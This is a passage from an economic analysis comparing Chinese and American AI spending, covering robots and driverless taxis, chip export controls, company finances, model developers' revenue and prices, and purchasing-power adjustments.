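The evidence supports the claim that China favours chip factories relative to AI itself. In 2025, chipmakers in China spent about 72 cents on equipment for every dollar of Chinese AI capex. The American figure was about 3 cents, or 6 cents with Nvidia's research included. SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer of chipmaking equipment until at least 2028, but expects Chinese spending to grow more slowly in 2026.

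## How much of the spending on robots and self-driving vehicles is AI spending?

AI is only a small part of what companies spend on robots and cars. At Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, it was probably around a tenth of costs in 2025. The share is close to zero for conventional factory robots, but can be more than half for a driverless taxi company with a small fleet. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, but Waymo, an American company, has received the largest sums for driverless taxis.

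### Four kinds of machine

Reports on "physical AI" often combine four kinds of spending, and the share that goes to AI varies widely among them. This table gives rough estimates of each share.

| | AI share of costs | What most of the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional industrial robots | Close to zero | Arms, motors, gears, controllers |
| Humanoid and other learning-based robots | About 10% at Unitree in 2025 | Joints, motors, batteries, assembly |
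| Driver assistance in ordinary cars | A few percent | Batteries, bodies, factories |
| Driverless taxis | Over half in a small fleet, much less in a large one | Vehicles, sensors, depots, staff |

A robot's humanoid shape is a poor guide to how much AI it contains. In *Embodied AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) point out that many humanoids can do only a narrow task, such as waving at visitors from a reception desk. They reserve the term "embodied AI" for machines that make their own decisions and learn from the results.

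For ordinary cars, the AI share of spending depends heavily on how many cars the company sells. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 billion yuan a year on its driver-assistance model and builds 500,000 cars for 120,000 yuan each (invented figures). The model accounts for 3% of its costs. If the company builds two million cars with the same spending on the model, the share falls below 1%. The processor that runs the model in each car would also count as AI-specific, while the cameras and brakes would be adjacent. Counting all of Avatr's funding round as AI investment is therefore very misleading.

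Driverless taxi companies start out with AI as a large share of their spending. WeRide, one of the larger Chinese ones, spent about 1.1 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, three times its revenue. The AI share falls as the fleet grows, so a falling share can mean that the business is succeeding. In another invented example, a company spends $200 million a year on its driving model and buys cars at $50,000 each. If it buys 1,000 cars, the model accounts for 80% of the total. If it buys 20,000, the model accounts for 17%.

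### What robot counts measure

Factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), which cites the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. American factories installed about 34,200, a figure calculated from the 11% rise to 38,000 in 2025 reported in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The gap widened in 2025, when China installed 354,000 and the United States almost 38,500, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

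These figures measure automation, so they count an arm that repeats a programmed path the same as one guided by a trained model. Electronics firms, carmakers, and metal and machinery producers installed 72% of China's new robots in 2025, based on the numbers in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Such firms were buying robots long before today's AI models existed. The counts also show where robots are used, but not who pays to develop them. Foreign suppliers sold 45% of the robots that Chinese factories installed that year.

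China's lead also depends on the country's size. China has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, fewer than the United States, according to an IFR release reprinted by I-Connect007.

Much less is spent on industrial robots than on AI data centres. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of industrial robot installations worldwide at $16.7 billion. If that covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average robot cost about $31,000. At that price, the robots installed that year cost about $9 billion in China and about $1 billion in the United States. Even if 5% of the Chinese sum paid for AI, which seems generous, that would be less than $0.5 billion, compared with about $68 billion of Chinese AI capex in 2025.

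### Unitree's accounts

Unitree had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. Its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), reports revenue of 1,699 million yuan for 2025. Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan of that and four-legged robots 698 million, according to *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026).

| Unitree's costs, 2025 | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Making the products | 672 | 67% |
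| Research and development | 145 | 14% |
| Selling | 141 | 14% |
| Administration | 51 | 5% |
| Total | 1,009 | 100% |

The table leaves out 349 million yuan of shares for employees, which Unitree recorded as an administrative cost although it paid no cash for them. It also leaves out about 50 million yuan that the company spent on equipment and other long-lived assets.

Research is the only one of Unitree's costs that clearly includes AI development, such as models that turn spoken or written instructions into movements. But it also covers hardware, including joints, lightweight frames and cooling systems. Of the money from its share offering that Unitree plans to spend on research and product development, 57% is for AI models. Applying that percentage to research spending in 2025 gives a rough estimate of 82 million yuan, or 8% of costs. This is probably too high, because Unitree built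 its business on hardware and now wants to catch up in software. But the estimate leaves out the robots' processors, which run AI models. If those made up a tenth of manufacturing costs, they would add nearly seven percentage points.

The planned spending is much more heavily weighted towards AI:

| Planned use of the share offering | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for robots | 2,022 | 48% |
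| Robot bodies | 1,110 | 26% |
| New products | 445 | 11% |
| Factory | 624 | 15% |

The money for models is 14 times what Unitree spent on all its research in 2025. It will pay for computing, a training platform and data collection from real robots, all of which count as AI-specific.

But Unitree's offering was expected to raise 5.92 billion yuan after fees, more than its target of 4.20 billion (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). If the budget for models stays the same, it will use about a third of the money rather than nearly half.

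How researchers classify Unitree matters more than any of these adjustments. China's industrial classification puts it among manufacturers of general equipment, so its investment would probably appear under machinery in official statistics. A keyword search for AI companies would count all of that investment as AI.

The money raised is also a poor guide to what Unitree spends. At the end of 2025 it already held about 2.6 billion yuan in cash, deposits and other financial investments, four-fifths of its assets. It spent only about 195 million yuan on research and equipment that year. At that rate, the 6.1 billion yuan from the offering would last more than 30 years, although Unitree clearly intends to spend faster.

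### Does China put in more money?

Unitree's offering was worth $904 million, according to The Business Times' *Unitree Robotics surges 629% after US$904 million Shanghai IPO*. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026) reports that the first-day rise in the share price took the company's market value to 445 billion yuan. That rise brought Unitree no money, so it doesn't count as investment.

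| Company | Money | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree (China) | $0.9bn | Share offering, 2026 |
| Pony.ai (China) | About $0.9bn | Hong Kong share offering, 2025 |
| WeRide (China) | About $0.3bn | Hong Kong share offering, 2025 |
| Apollo Go (China) | No separate figure | Part of Baidu |
| Figure (United States) | Over $1bn | Private funding round, 2025 |
| Waymo (United States) | $16bn | Private funding round, 2026 |
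| Tesla (United States) | Over $20bn | Capex planned for 2026 |

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised almost eight times as much in one round as the three Chinese share offerings combined. Tesla's figure is hard to use because, when the company announced it in January 2026, it covered car and battery factories as well as AI computing, driverless taxis and Optimus, its humanoid robot.

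The leading humanoid makers, Figure in the United States and Unitree in China, each raised around $1 billion, but China has many more such companies. Yicai reported that Chinese embodied AI companies raised nearly $14 billion, apparently in the first half of 2026. *Unitree set for STAR Market debut Wednesday, may reshape humanoid robot valuations* (Global Times, 2026) cites media estimates that 30 to 50 Chinese robotics firms are preparing to list in Hong Kong. Chinese companies may well raise more than American ones for robots alone, but there is no American total that uses the same definition.

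State money adds less than the announcements suggest. The city of Beijing has a 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, but over its 15-year life that comes to less than $1 billion a year. Shanghai's embodied AI fund started with 560 million yuan ($77 million), according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer. The far larger figure in the title of IFR's *China to invest 1 trillion yuan in robotics and high tech industries* covers high-tech industries in general.

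The state also invests by buying shares in ordinary stock offerings. In Unitree's offering, the national social security fund and companies linked to state-owned oil, power and telecoms groups bought shares worth about 549 million yuan, or 9% of the offering, based on the allotments published in China Securities Journal (2026). A count of guidance funds would not include this money.

The claim that China spends more on these industries is therefore only partly right. China clearly spends more on conventional industrial robots, which use hardly any AI, and it may spend more on humanoids. It has probably raised less for driverless taxis, although this is less certain because Baidu doesn't publish its spending.

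China's preference for robots and vehicles is clearer when measured as a share of AI funding. Embodied AI received almost a third of AI funding in China. To match that share in the first quarter of 2026, American robot and vehicle companies would have needed to raise at least $86 billion, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised so much. That is more than five times Waymo's round, and more than all the other AI companies in the world raised.

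Adding only the AI part would change China's total very little. If other Chinese companies divide their money as Unitree plans to, between a third and a half of the $14 billion, or $5–7 billion, will go to models, data and computing. That equals 3–5% of the AI capex that Rhodium Group expects in China in 2026. If the second half of the year matches the first, the percentages will double. Some of the money will also buy servers already counted in the capex figure.

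### Too many humanoids?

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. It said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and that the market could fill with near-identical products.

Sales figures partly support the warning. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025 at an average price of about 158,000 yuan ($23,000). JPMorgan, cited by The Business Times, puts worldwide shipments that year at 18,000. At Unitree's average price, these would have sold for about $420 million. Chinese investors put more than 30 times that much into embodied AI in half a year, though some of the money went to companies that make other machines.

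Much of the current demand comes from research, teaching and performances. Unitree warns in its prospectus that falling interest in renting robots could lead to price cuts. Its profit, excluding one-off items, fell 53% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, even though revenue grew 68%.

JPMorgan is more optimistic and expects shipments of 1.75 million humanoids in 2030. If it is right, today's factories will be far too small. But sales would have to grow almost a hundredfold in five years, and neither cheaper hardware nor government support guarantees that the robots will be useful enough to sell in those numbers.

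### Why the money goes there

China's main advantage is that it already makes most of the parts. Electric cars and robots both need batteries, motors and sensors, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes China's lead in physical AI to the suppliers these industries share and to cheap mass production. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer give the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The Chinese company Hesai makes lidar for self-driving vehicles, and robots can use it too.

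Unitree needs little machinery because outside suppliers make many of its custom parts and workers assemble most of its robots by hand. At the end of 2025, its machinery was worth 11 million yuan (about $1.7 million). Its cheapest humanoid sells for 29,900 yuan (about $4,400). Comparing spending in dollars may therefore understate how much robot development China gets for its money.

Labour supply is another reason. China's population is ageing, and the IFR expects labour shortages to keep demand for robots growing by 5–10% a year until 2029. A 2024 report by a research institute under China's industry ministry suggests that embodied AI could take over dangerous jobs and help care for old people. For now, labour shortages explain purchases of ordinary industrial robots better than investment in humanoids, which do little productive work.

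National planning also directs money towards machines. Xi Jinping has long argued that China should rely on the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and essential services. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer trace this view partly to the 2008 financial crisis. In March 2025, the government's annual work report named embodied AI as an industry of the future. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 is meant to turn AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Provinces have followed with their own programmes, which adds to the duplication that local competition already causes.

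The plans have military and commercial aims as well. According to the Chinese army's newspaper, embodied AI should produce weapons that need less human control and are harder to jam. If the technology works, China could also become the main supplier of robots to other countries. The Carnegie study describes these as long-term bets, since most of the industry is still limited to research, small-batch production and trials.

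Brookings adds that export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards physical uses of AI. This can only be part of the explanation, because robots need advanced chips too. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list limited access to chips and computing and dependence on imported force sensors among the main weaknesses of China's embodied AI industry.

### Do robots make general AI models better?

If robots and cars produced data that improved AI models in general, investing in them would also be an indirect way of investing in frontier models. Some influential Chinese researchers believe they do. Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that language models have learned to use language, but that AI needs to act in the physical world and learn from it to match the full range of human abilities.

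If he is right, China would benefit most, because robots could collect data in its many factories. Some developers seem interested. DeepSeek bought 2.31% of the shares in Unitree's offering and agreed to hold them for three years. Unitree said the partnership could help robots better understand complex surroundings. But that would benefit robots, and DeepSeek paid only about 141 million yuan ($21 million).

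There is also some experimental evidence from Nvidia. In 2025 it trained a model on videos and questions about physical situations, and the model's scores on tests of physical reasoning improved. But the tests were Nvidia's own and covered the same kind of skill as the training. They did not show that the model became better at mathematics, programming or writing.

So far, knowledge has moved mainly in the other direction, from general models to robots. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. UBTech, another Chinese humanoid maker, used a reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1 in the robots it tested in a car factory in 2025.

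Training on robot data can even make the original model worse. Google found this in 2023 with PaLM-E, which it trained on text, images and robot tasks together. The mix helped with the robot tasks, but the smallest version lost most of its ability to generate language, while the largest lost only a little. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence found that training a new movement module could damage the knowledge already in the underlying model. It solved the problem by stopping the module's training signals from changing that model. These experiments suggest that developers can protect a model's general skills during robot training, but not that the training improves those skills.

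The data are also scarcer than one would expect in a country with two million industrial robots. A robot that repeats one programmed path produces almost nothing new to learn from. Chinese developers often struggle to get data from factories, and some have asked the government to open up the records of state-owned companies. Unitree names the lack of good data as one of its industry's main obstacles. Even good recordings may not transfer well to other robots, because they are specific to one machine's joints and sensors.

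Current evidence better supports the view that work on robot models does little to improve general AI models. The money Unitree spends on its models is AI-specific, but it is mostly an investment in better robots. A convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical general models, one with robot data and one with the same amount of other data, and compare them on tasks unrelated to robots. If the model trained with robot data did clearly better, China's spending on embodied AI should count for much more in comparisons of frontier AI.

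## Why does less money go into AI models in China?

China's technology companies invest less in AI than American ones mainly because the businesses that fund it are smaller. In 2025 a shortage of advanced chips also kept them from investing as large a share of their cash as American companies did. Chip supplies improved in 2026 and spending doubled, so money is now becoming a limit too. Low prices for Chinese models make money tighter. Government policy has more influence on where public money goes than on what private companies want to build.

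Each of the four common explanations predicts something different:

| If the main limit is | we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Chips | Companies with spare cash, and more spending as soon as supplies improve |
| Finance | Spending close to or above cash flow, and expensive borrowing |
| Low prices | Heavy use of models but little revenue |
| Policy | Little interest in costly models even when chips and cash are available |

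### Too few chips

American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best AI chips. Tencent provides the clearest evidence that these controls have held investment down. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, whereas Alibaba could produce its own and had better access to data centres abroad. Tencent still had money to invest, with 146.9 billion yuan more in cash than it owed at the end of March 2026, according to CIW's *Tencent’s AI bet hardens at RMB10.5B Q2 cost*.

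Orders also far exceeded supply. By December 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China, though it is not Nvidia's best. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, the orders would be worth $40 billion, more than half of China's AI capex in 2025. Some of the orders were probably inflated, because buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

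Changes in access to Nvidia's H200 chip during 2026 offer a partial test. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January Beijing approved imports of several hundred thousand. By May Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. ByteDance and Tencent did not receive about 10,000 chips each until the weeks before 19 August, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in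 Small Shipments* (2026).

Spending had already jumped by then. The combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose 105% in the second quarter from a year earlier, to 126 billion yuan, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported by the Chinese financial site JRJ. The companies' own figures imply a slightly larger rise of about 114%, to 131.9 billion yuan. Alibaba's capex grew 75%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), and Tencent's grew 176%. Baidu's grew about 200%, according to NextFin News.

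H200 deliveries therefore cannot have caused the jump in spending, although companies may have built data centres because they expected to get the chips. Rhodium Group points to a larger supply of Chinese chips and advanced chips that companies accessed through third countries. This explanation still fits the view that a lack of chips had limited spending, because spending rose when other chips became available.

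The deliveries also explain little of the change in capex that followed. Tencent's capex rose by 28.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, to 81.4 billion. A place in the modern rack described by Carpinelli and colleagues costs $62,500 per chip, including the building and cooling. Even at that price, 10,000 H200s would account for only about 4 billion yuan of Tencent's increase. Alibaba's capex fell over the same period, from 67.7 billion yuan to 50.5 billion.

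Beijing itself caused part of the chip shortage. In August 2025 it told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, and regulators later barred ByteDance from using them in new data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. In January 2026 Reuters called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier to H200 shipments. Even approved purchases help less than they appear to, because most of the H200s that each company may buy under its American licence must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

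In November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200, and Washington restricted the renting of advanced American chips in third countries, CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports. Tencent expects the restrictions to slow the training of its next model but not to hurt its cloud revenue much, because its cloud mainly runs inference on Chinese chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*). If Chinese capital spending falls short of forecasts in 2027 while companies still have cash and cheap loans, a shortage of chips will be a more likely reason than a lack of money.

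Electricity supply is a common obstacle for American data centres but a much smaller problem in China. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 51 in the United States, according to Huxiu.

### Too little money

Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's study of AI financing, thinks finance "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, Stan reports. His main evidence is free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its running costs and capital spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

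But this fall in free cash flow is largely a result of higher AI spending, so it cannot explain why the companies spent less in earlier years. Tencent alone paid 51.4 billion yuan in advance for computing power in the second quarter. Without that payment, the three companies' free cash flow would have been about 35 billion yuan. Rhodium Group treats the payment as separate from Tencent's capex, whereas NextFin News includes it. If Rhodium Group is right, Tencent paid about 110 billion yuan for equipment and computing that quarter, nearly twice its capex alone.

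American companies have run short of cash too. Free cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They responded by borrowing $163 billion in those six months, net of repayments.

Large Chinese companies can also borrow, and at lower rates than American ones. Tencent paid a median of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans in 2025, while the five American companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Chinese companies mostly borrow from banks, which ask for less disclosure than bond investors and readily accept data centres as collateral. In September 2026 ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China. A shortage of loans is therefore unlikely to be holding the largest companies back.

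Chinese internet companies invest less than American ones mainly because their businesses generate less cash. According to UBS figures in Yicai Global, Chinese cloud providers spent 50% of their operating cash flow on capex in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 71% for American ones. The chip shortage may account for that difference. But if the leading Chinese internet companies had spent 71% for the whole year, their capex would have been about $80 billion instead of $57 billion, and American companies would still have spent about seven times as much, instead of ten.

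Jefferies' figures support this. Over the four quarters to June 2026, capex equalled 111% of cloud revenue at the Chinese companies and 119% at the American ones. Chinese companies were investing almost as much relative to their much smaller cloud businesses. The chip shortage may partly explain why those businesses are smaller, since Tencent said in 2025 that it was keeping scarce AI chips for its own use instead of renting them to customers.

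### What the model developers earn

The start-ups that develop models have no advertising or shopping business to draw on, so they depend more on their own revenue. Rhodium Group compares developers by annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year.

| Developer | Annual recurring revenue | Company value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65bn | $21 |
| OpenAI | $40bn | $34 |
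| ByteDance | $4.0bn | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4bn | – |
| Zhipu | $1.6bn | $46 |
| Moonshot | $1.0bn | $50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8bn | – |
| DeepSeek | $0.5bn | $163 |
| **All Chinese models** | **$10.7bn** | – |

All Chinese models together bring in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison is only approximate because the companies are growing so fast. Zhipu's revenue figure, for example, had risen twentyfold since January, according to the business magazine Expansión. The gap is smaller relative to investment. Chinese model revenue equals about 8% of China's AI capex for 2026, while the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone equals about 13% of US AI capex.

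Low revenue has not frightened investors away. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion in 2025. Moonshot's value rose from $4 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. As the table shows, investors pay more for each dollar of revenue at Chinese developers than at American ones. (DeepSeek's multiple is uncertain. It raised money in 2026 at a value of just over $50 billion, which would make the figure about $100.)

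The sums are still small by American standards. The 179 billion yuan is about $27 billion, while OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, according to Global Neighbours. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company cannot afford to train the largest models.

Model developers also have fewer ways to raise money than companies that own hardware. A bank can seize servers if a borrower fails to pay, but not a researcher's knowledge. Huxiu reports that finance leasing companies, which buy equipment and rent it to the operator, took part in 54.3% of new Chinese computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026. Leasing still carries risk, and 15 leasing companies lost money when a heavily indebted company in Sichuan went bankrupt. A developer without servers has to sell shares, which is much harder when the stock market is falling.

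### Foreign investors

Foreign investors once supplied much of China's venture capital but have since pulled back. Wang links the changing sources of funding to shifts in Chinese and international policy. Tng and George report that venture investment in China was still below its 2021 peak in early 2026, although AI received a growing share.

Beijing's crackdown on internet companies, which began in late 2020, is a more likely cause of the start of this retreat than American restrictions, which came after it had begun. President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology in August 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025. They ban some deals and require investors to report others.

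The rules probably matter more now. Without them, some of the American money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone to DeepSeek or Moonshot, especially since American companies use products from both. But the earlier retreat affected Chinese start-ups of all kinds, so it does little to explain why model developers in particular received less.

### Cheap and open models

Chinese developers charge far less than American ones. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with most leading Chinese models, $1 to $2 with the most expensive GPT models and $2 to $4 with Anthropic's Claude, according to estimates by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that Rhodium Group cites.

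Many people use the models without paying. Models in China processed about 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, or less than a tenth of a US cent per user, mostly from shopping commissions. Chinese companies and consumers rarely pay for software, according to Goldman Sachs, and the leading chatbots are free.

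Many Chinese developers also release their models with open weights, so any cloud company can run the models and charge for them without paying the developer. Moonshot, however, is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from services based on its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has some bargaining power because K3 is too large for most companies to run themselves, so customers need a big cloud provider.

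Chinese developers can charge low prices without losing money, but each task leaves much less to pay for research and training. DeepSeek reportedly keeps 83% of what it charges developers after paying to run the model, about the same share as Anthropic. At that margin, a task priced at $0.10 leaves about 8 cents, while a $3 task at an 80% margin leaves $2.40. The developer charging $0.10 has to sell 29 times as many tasks to pay for the same training run. Most Chinese developers have lower margins than DeepSeek. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%.

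Chinese companies also gain from AI in ways that revenue from models doesn't include. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter of 2026, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company credits AI for much of the growth. Free models can be a sensible investment for large companies like these, but they work less well for a start-up, which has nothing else to sell.

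Recent price rises will help show how much of the low revenue is due to developers' own choices. Most Chinese developers and cloud companies raised prices in 2026, and DeepSeek now charges more at peak times, which suggests that it is short of computing power. But the public strongly criticized ByteDance when it tested paid Doubao subscriptions. If customers accept higher prices, developers were charging too little. If they switch to a rival, competition is keeping revenue down, and no single company can solve that.

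### What Beijing wants

Chinese policy emphasises using AI more than building the most capable model. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through research, industry, consumer services and government. Its target is for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, continues the programme. The government also wants AI to be cheap and widely available, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI*.

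State investment also favours chips over models. Government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of the equity invested in Chinese makers of AI chips and servers since 2023. Banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Direct government investment made up about 30% of the equity invested in AI cloud companies, while private investors provided most of the money for models and applications. Rhodium Group expects the state to keep favouring chips over developers of frontier models.

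Some Chinese companies still want to build frontier models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and DeepSeek are both pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* calls this a rare ambition in China, though both companies are among the country's leading developers. When Zhipu listed its shares, it said it would spend most of the money raised on improving its models, mainly by buying chips (Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama*, summarising a New York Times report). Liang's complaint about the cost of the largest models suggests that he would train them if he could.

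Private companies make most of the spending decisions. ByteDance raised its planned AI investment for 2026 to 200 billion yuan, more than three times the national AI fund. Global Times' *What are China's tech giants betting on with AI spending?* describes such investment as fully market-led, which the spending figures support. It also says that Chinese companies concentrate on applications, while American ones concentrate on chips and models.

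Policy affects AI models most through chips. Beijing restricted purchases from Nvidia to protect Chinese chipmakers, which left developers with less computing power. It relaxed the restrictions in 2026 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to an analysis reported in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). This suggests that Beijing cares about training advanced models.

### Why American companies can spend more

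The big American technology companies have very profitable businesses outside AI, and their cloud businesses are profitable too. In the first half of 2026, Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 39% and Google's had 34%. Alibaba's cloud division had a margin of 10%, on a slightly different measure of profit. Moody's says in Crowdfund Insider that profits outside the cloud help American companies absorb high capital spending.

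American technology companies can also borrow in a very large bond market. Meta, Alphabet and Oracle have issued bonds to fund several years of investment in advance, according to Caixin Global. Companies worldwide may issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

Investors' hopes explain much of the money that goes to developers. Ignoring the years of waiting, an investor who sees a 10% chance that OpenAI will one day be worth $10 trillion could justify valuing it at $1 trillion today, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. They seem to have similar hopes for Chinese developers, given how much they pay for each dollar of revenue. But Chinese developers will find it harder to become that valuable while customers at home pay so little. Goldman Sachs, cited by Bamboo Works, estimates that China's largest cloud companies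 earn 90–95% of their revenue in China.

### Is America investing too much?

Critics point out that the spending far exceeds what AI earns. If the $800 billion of American investment in 2026 lost its value evenly over five years, it would cost $160 billion a year, more than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025, according to media reports cited by Global Times. Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks, because suppliers sometimes invest in their own customers. When a chipmaker buys shares in a developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products, sales rise without any new demand from users. UBS saw no sign of such "circular financing" in China.

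American AI companies' revenue also depends on few customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of customers, according to spending data from the payments company Ramp. These large customers have strong reasons to look for cheaper models. In some weeks of 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up more than 30% of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Investors in the big technology companies' bonds have also become more cautious. For every dollar of bonds offered, they placed orders worth nearly $5 in February but less than $2 in July.

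Defenders of the spending reply that revenue is catching up quickly. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue was about $45 billion in the spring of 2026 and reached $65 billion by the time of Rhodium Group's September study. The new data centres also serve many other customers and the cloud companies' own search, advertising and office software, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to pay for all of them. The companies may also reasonably fear that building too little would cost more than building too much.

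On balance, the criticism applies more to developers and data-centre builders that depend on outside money than to Alphabet or Microsoft, which could survive several bad years. Jefferies argues that American cloud companies still face more risk than Chinese ones because they rely more on selling AI through the cloud, while Tencent and Alibaba can also use AI to improve advertising and online shopping. But this advantage is shrinking for Alibaba, whose e-commerce profit fell 44% in its last fiscal year during a price war.

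### How the limits reinforce one another

The size of Chinese companies' businesses explains more of the gap than the shortage of chips does, but the two are hard to separate over time, because a developer without enough chips can't serve all the customers it attracts. Weeks after listing on the stock market, Zhipu was looking for partners to share computing power and apologising to dissatisfied users. Lost sales leave less money for chips, which even a developer with money may not be able to buy.

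Chinese developers release open-weight models partly because of the same chip shortage. Other companies can run these models on their own computers, so a model can spread widely even if its developer has few chips. But those companies collect most of the revenue, and competition among them keeps prices low. Beijing's support for domestic chips may eventually ease the shortage, but so far it has made the shortage worse by limiting purchases from Nvidia.

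Chinese AI companies can earn more by selling abroad, where many customers are used to paying American prices. Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue abroad since late 2025, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Those sales could pay for more training, but they also expose the companies to foreign governments' restrictions on Chinese AI.

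## How much computing power and capability does the money buy?

A dollar spent on Chinese data centres seems to buy slightly less computing power than a dollar spent on American ones, because AI chips make up most of the cost and are no cheaper in China. But China seems to get far more model capability per dollar than the United States. It spends at most a fifth as much, yet its best models are only about six months behind, partly because following a leader costs less than leading.

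### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Economists convert yuan into dollars using either the market exchange rate, which is the price at which banks trade the two currencies, or purchasing power parity, which compares what the same goods and services cost in each country. China's GDP is two-thirds of America's at market rates but a third larger at purchasing power parity, according to Hindustan Times. Across the whole economy, a dollar converted into yuan therefore buys about twice as much in China as it would in the United States.

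The earlier sections compare spending at market exchange rates. Doubling the Chinese figures to adjust for lower prices would be right only if everything in a data centre cost half as much in China. Doubling them would raise Chinese AI capex from 15–20% of the American level, Rhodium Group's estimate, to 30–40%.

Land, labour and some equipment cost less in China, as does electricity in the western provinces. Among these, Inner Mongolia alone has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. AI chips are not cheaper, and buyers of smuggled Nvidia chips may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

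Chips also account for most of the spending. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50–75% of their capital spending on foreign chips alone, according to Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025). The table shows what a hypothetical American data centre, with chips making up 70% of its cost, would cost in China if everything else were half the price there.

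| Invented figures | United States | China, same chip price | China, chips at 1.5 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $700m | $700m | $1,050m |
| Everything else | $300m | $150m | $150m |
| Total | $1,000m | $850m | $1,200m |
| Computing power per dollar (US = 1) | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 |

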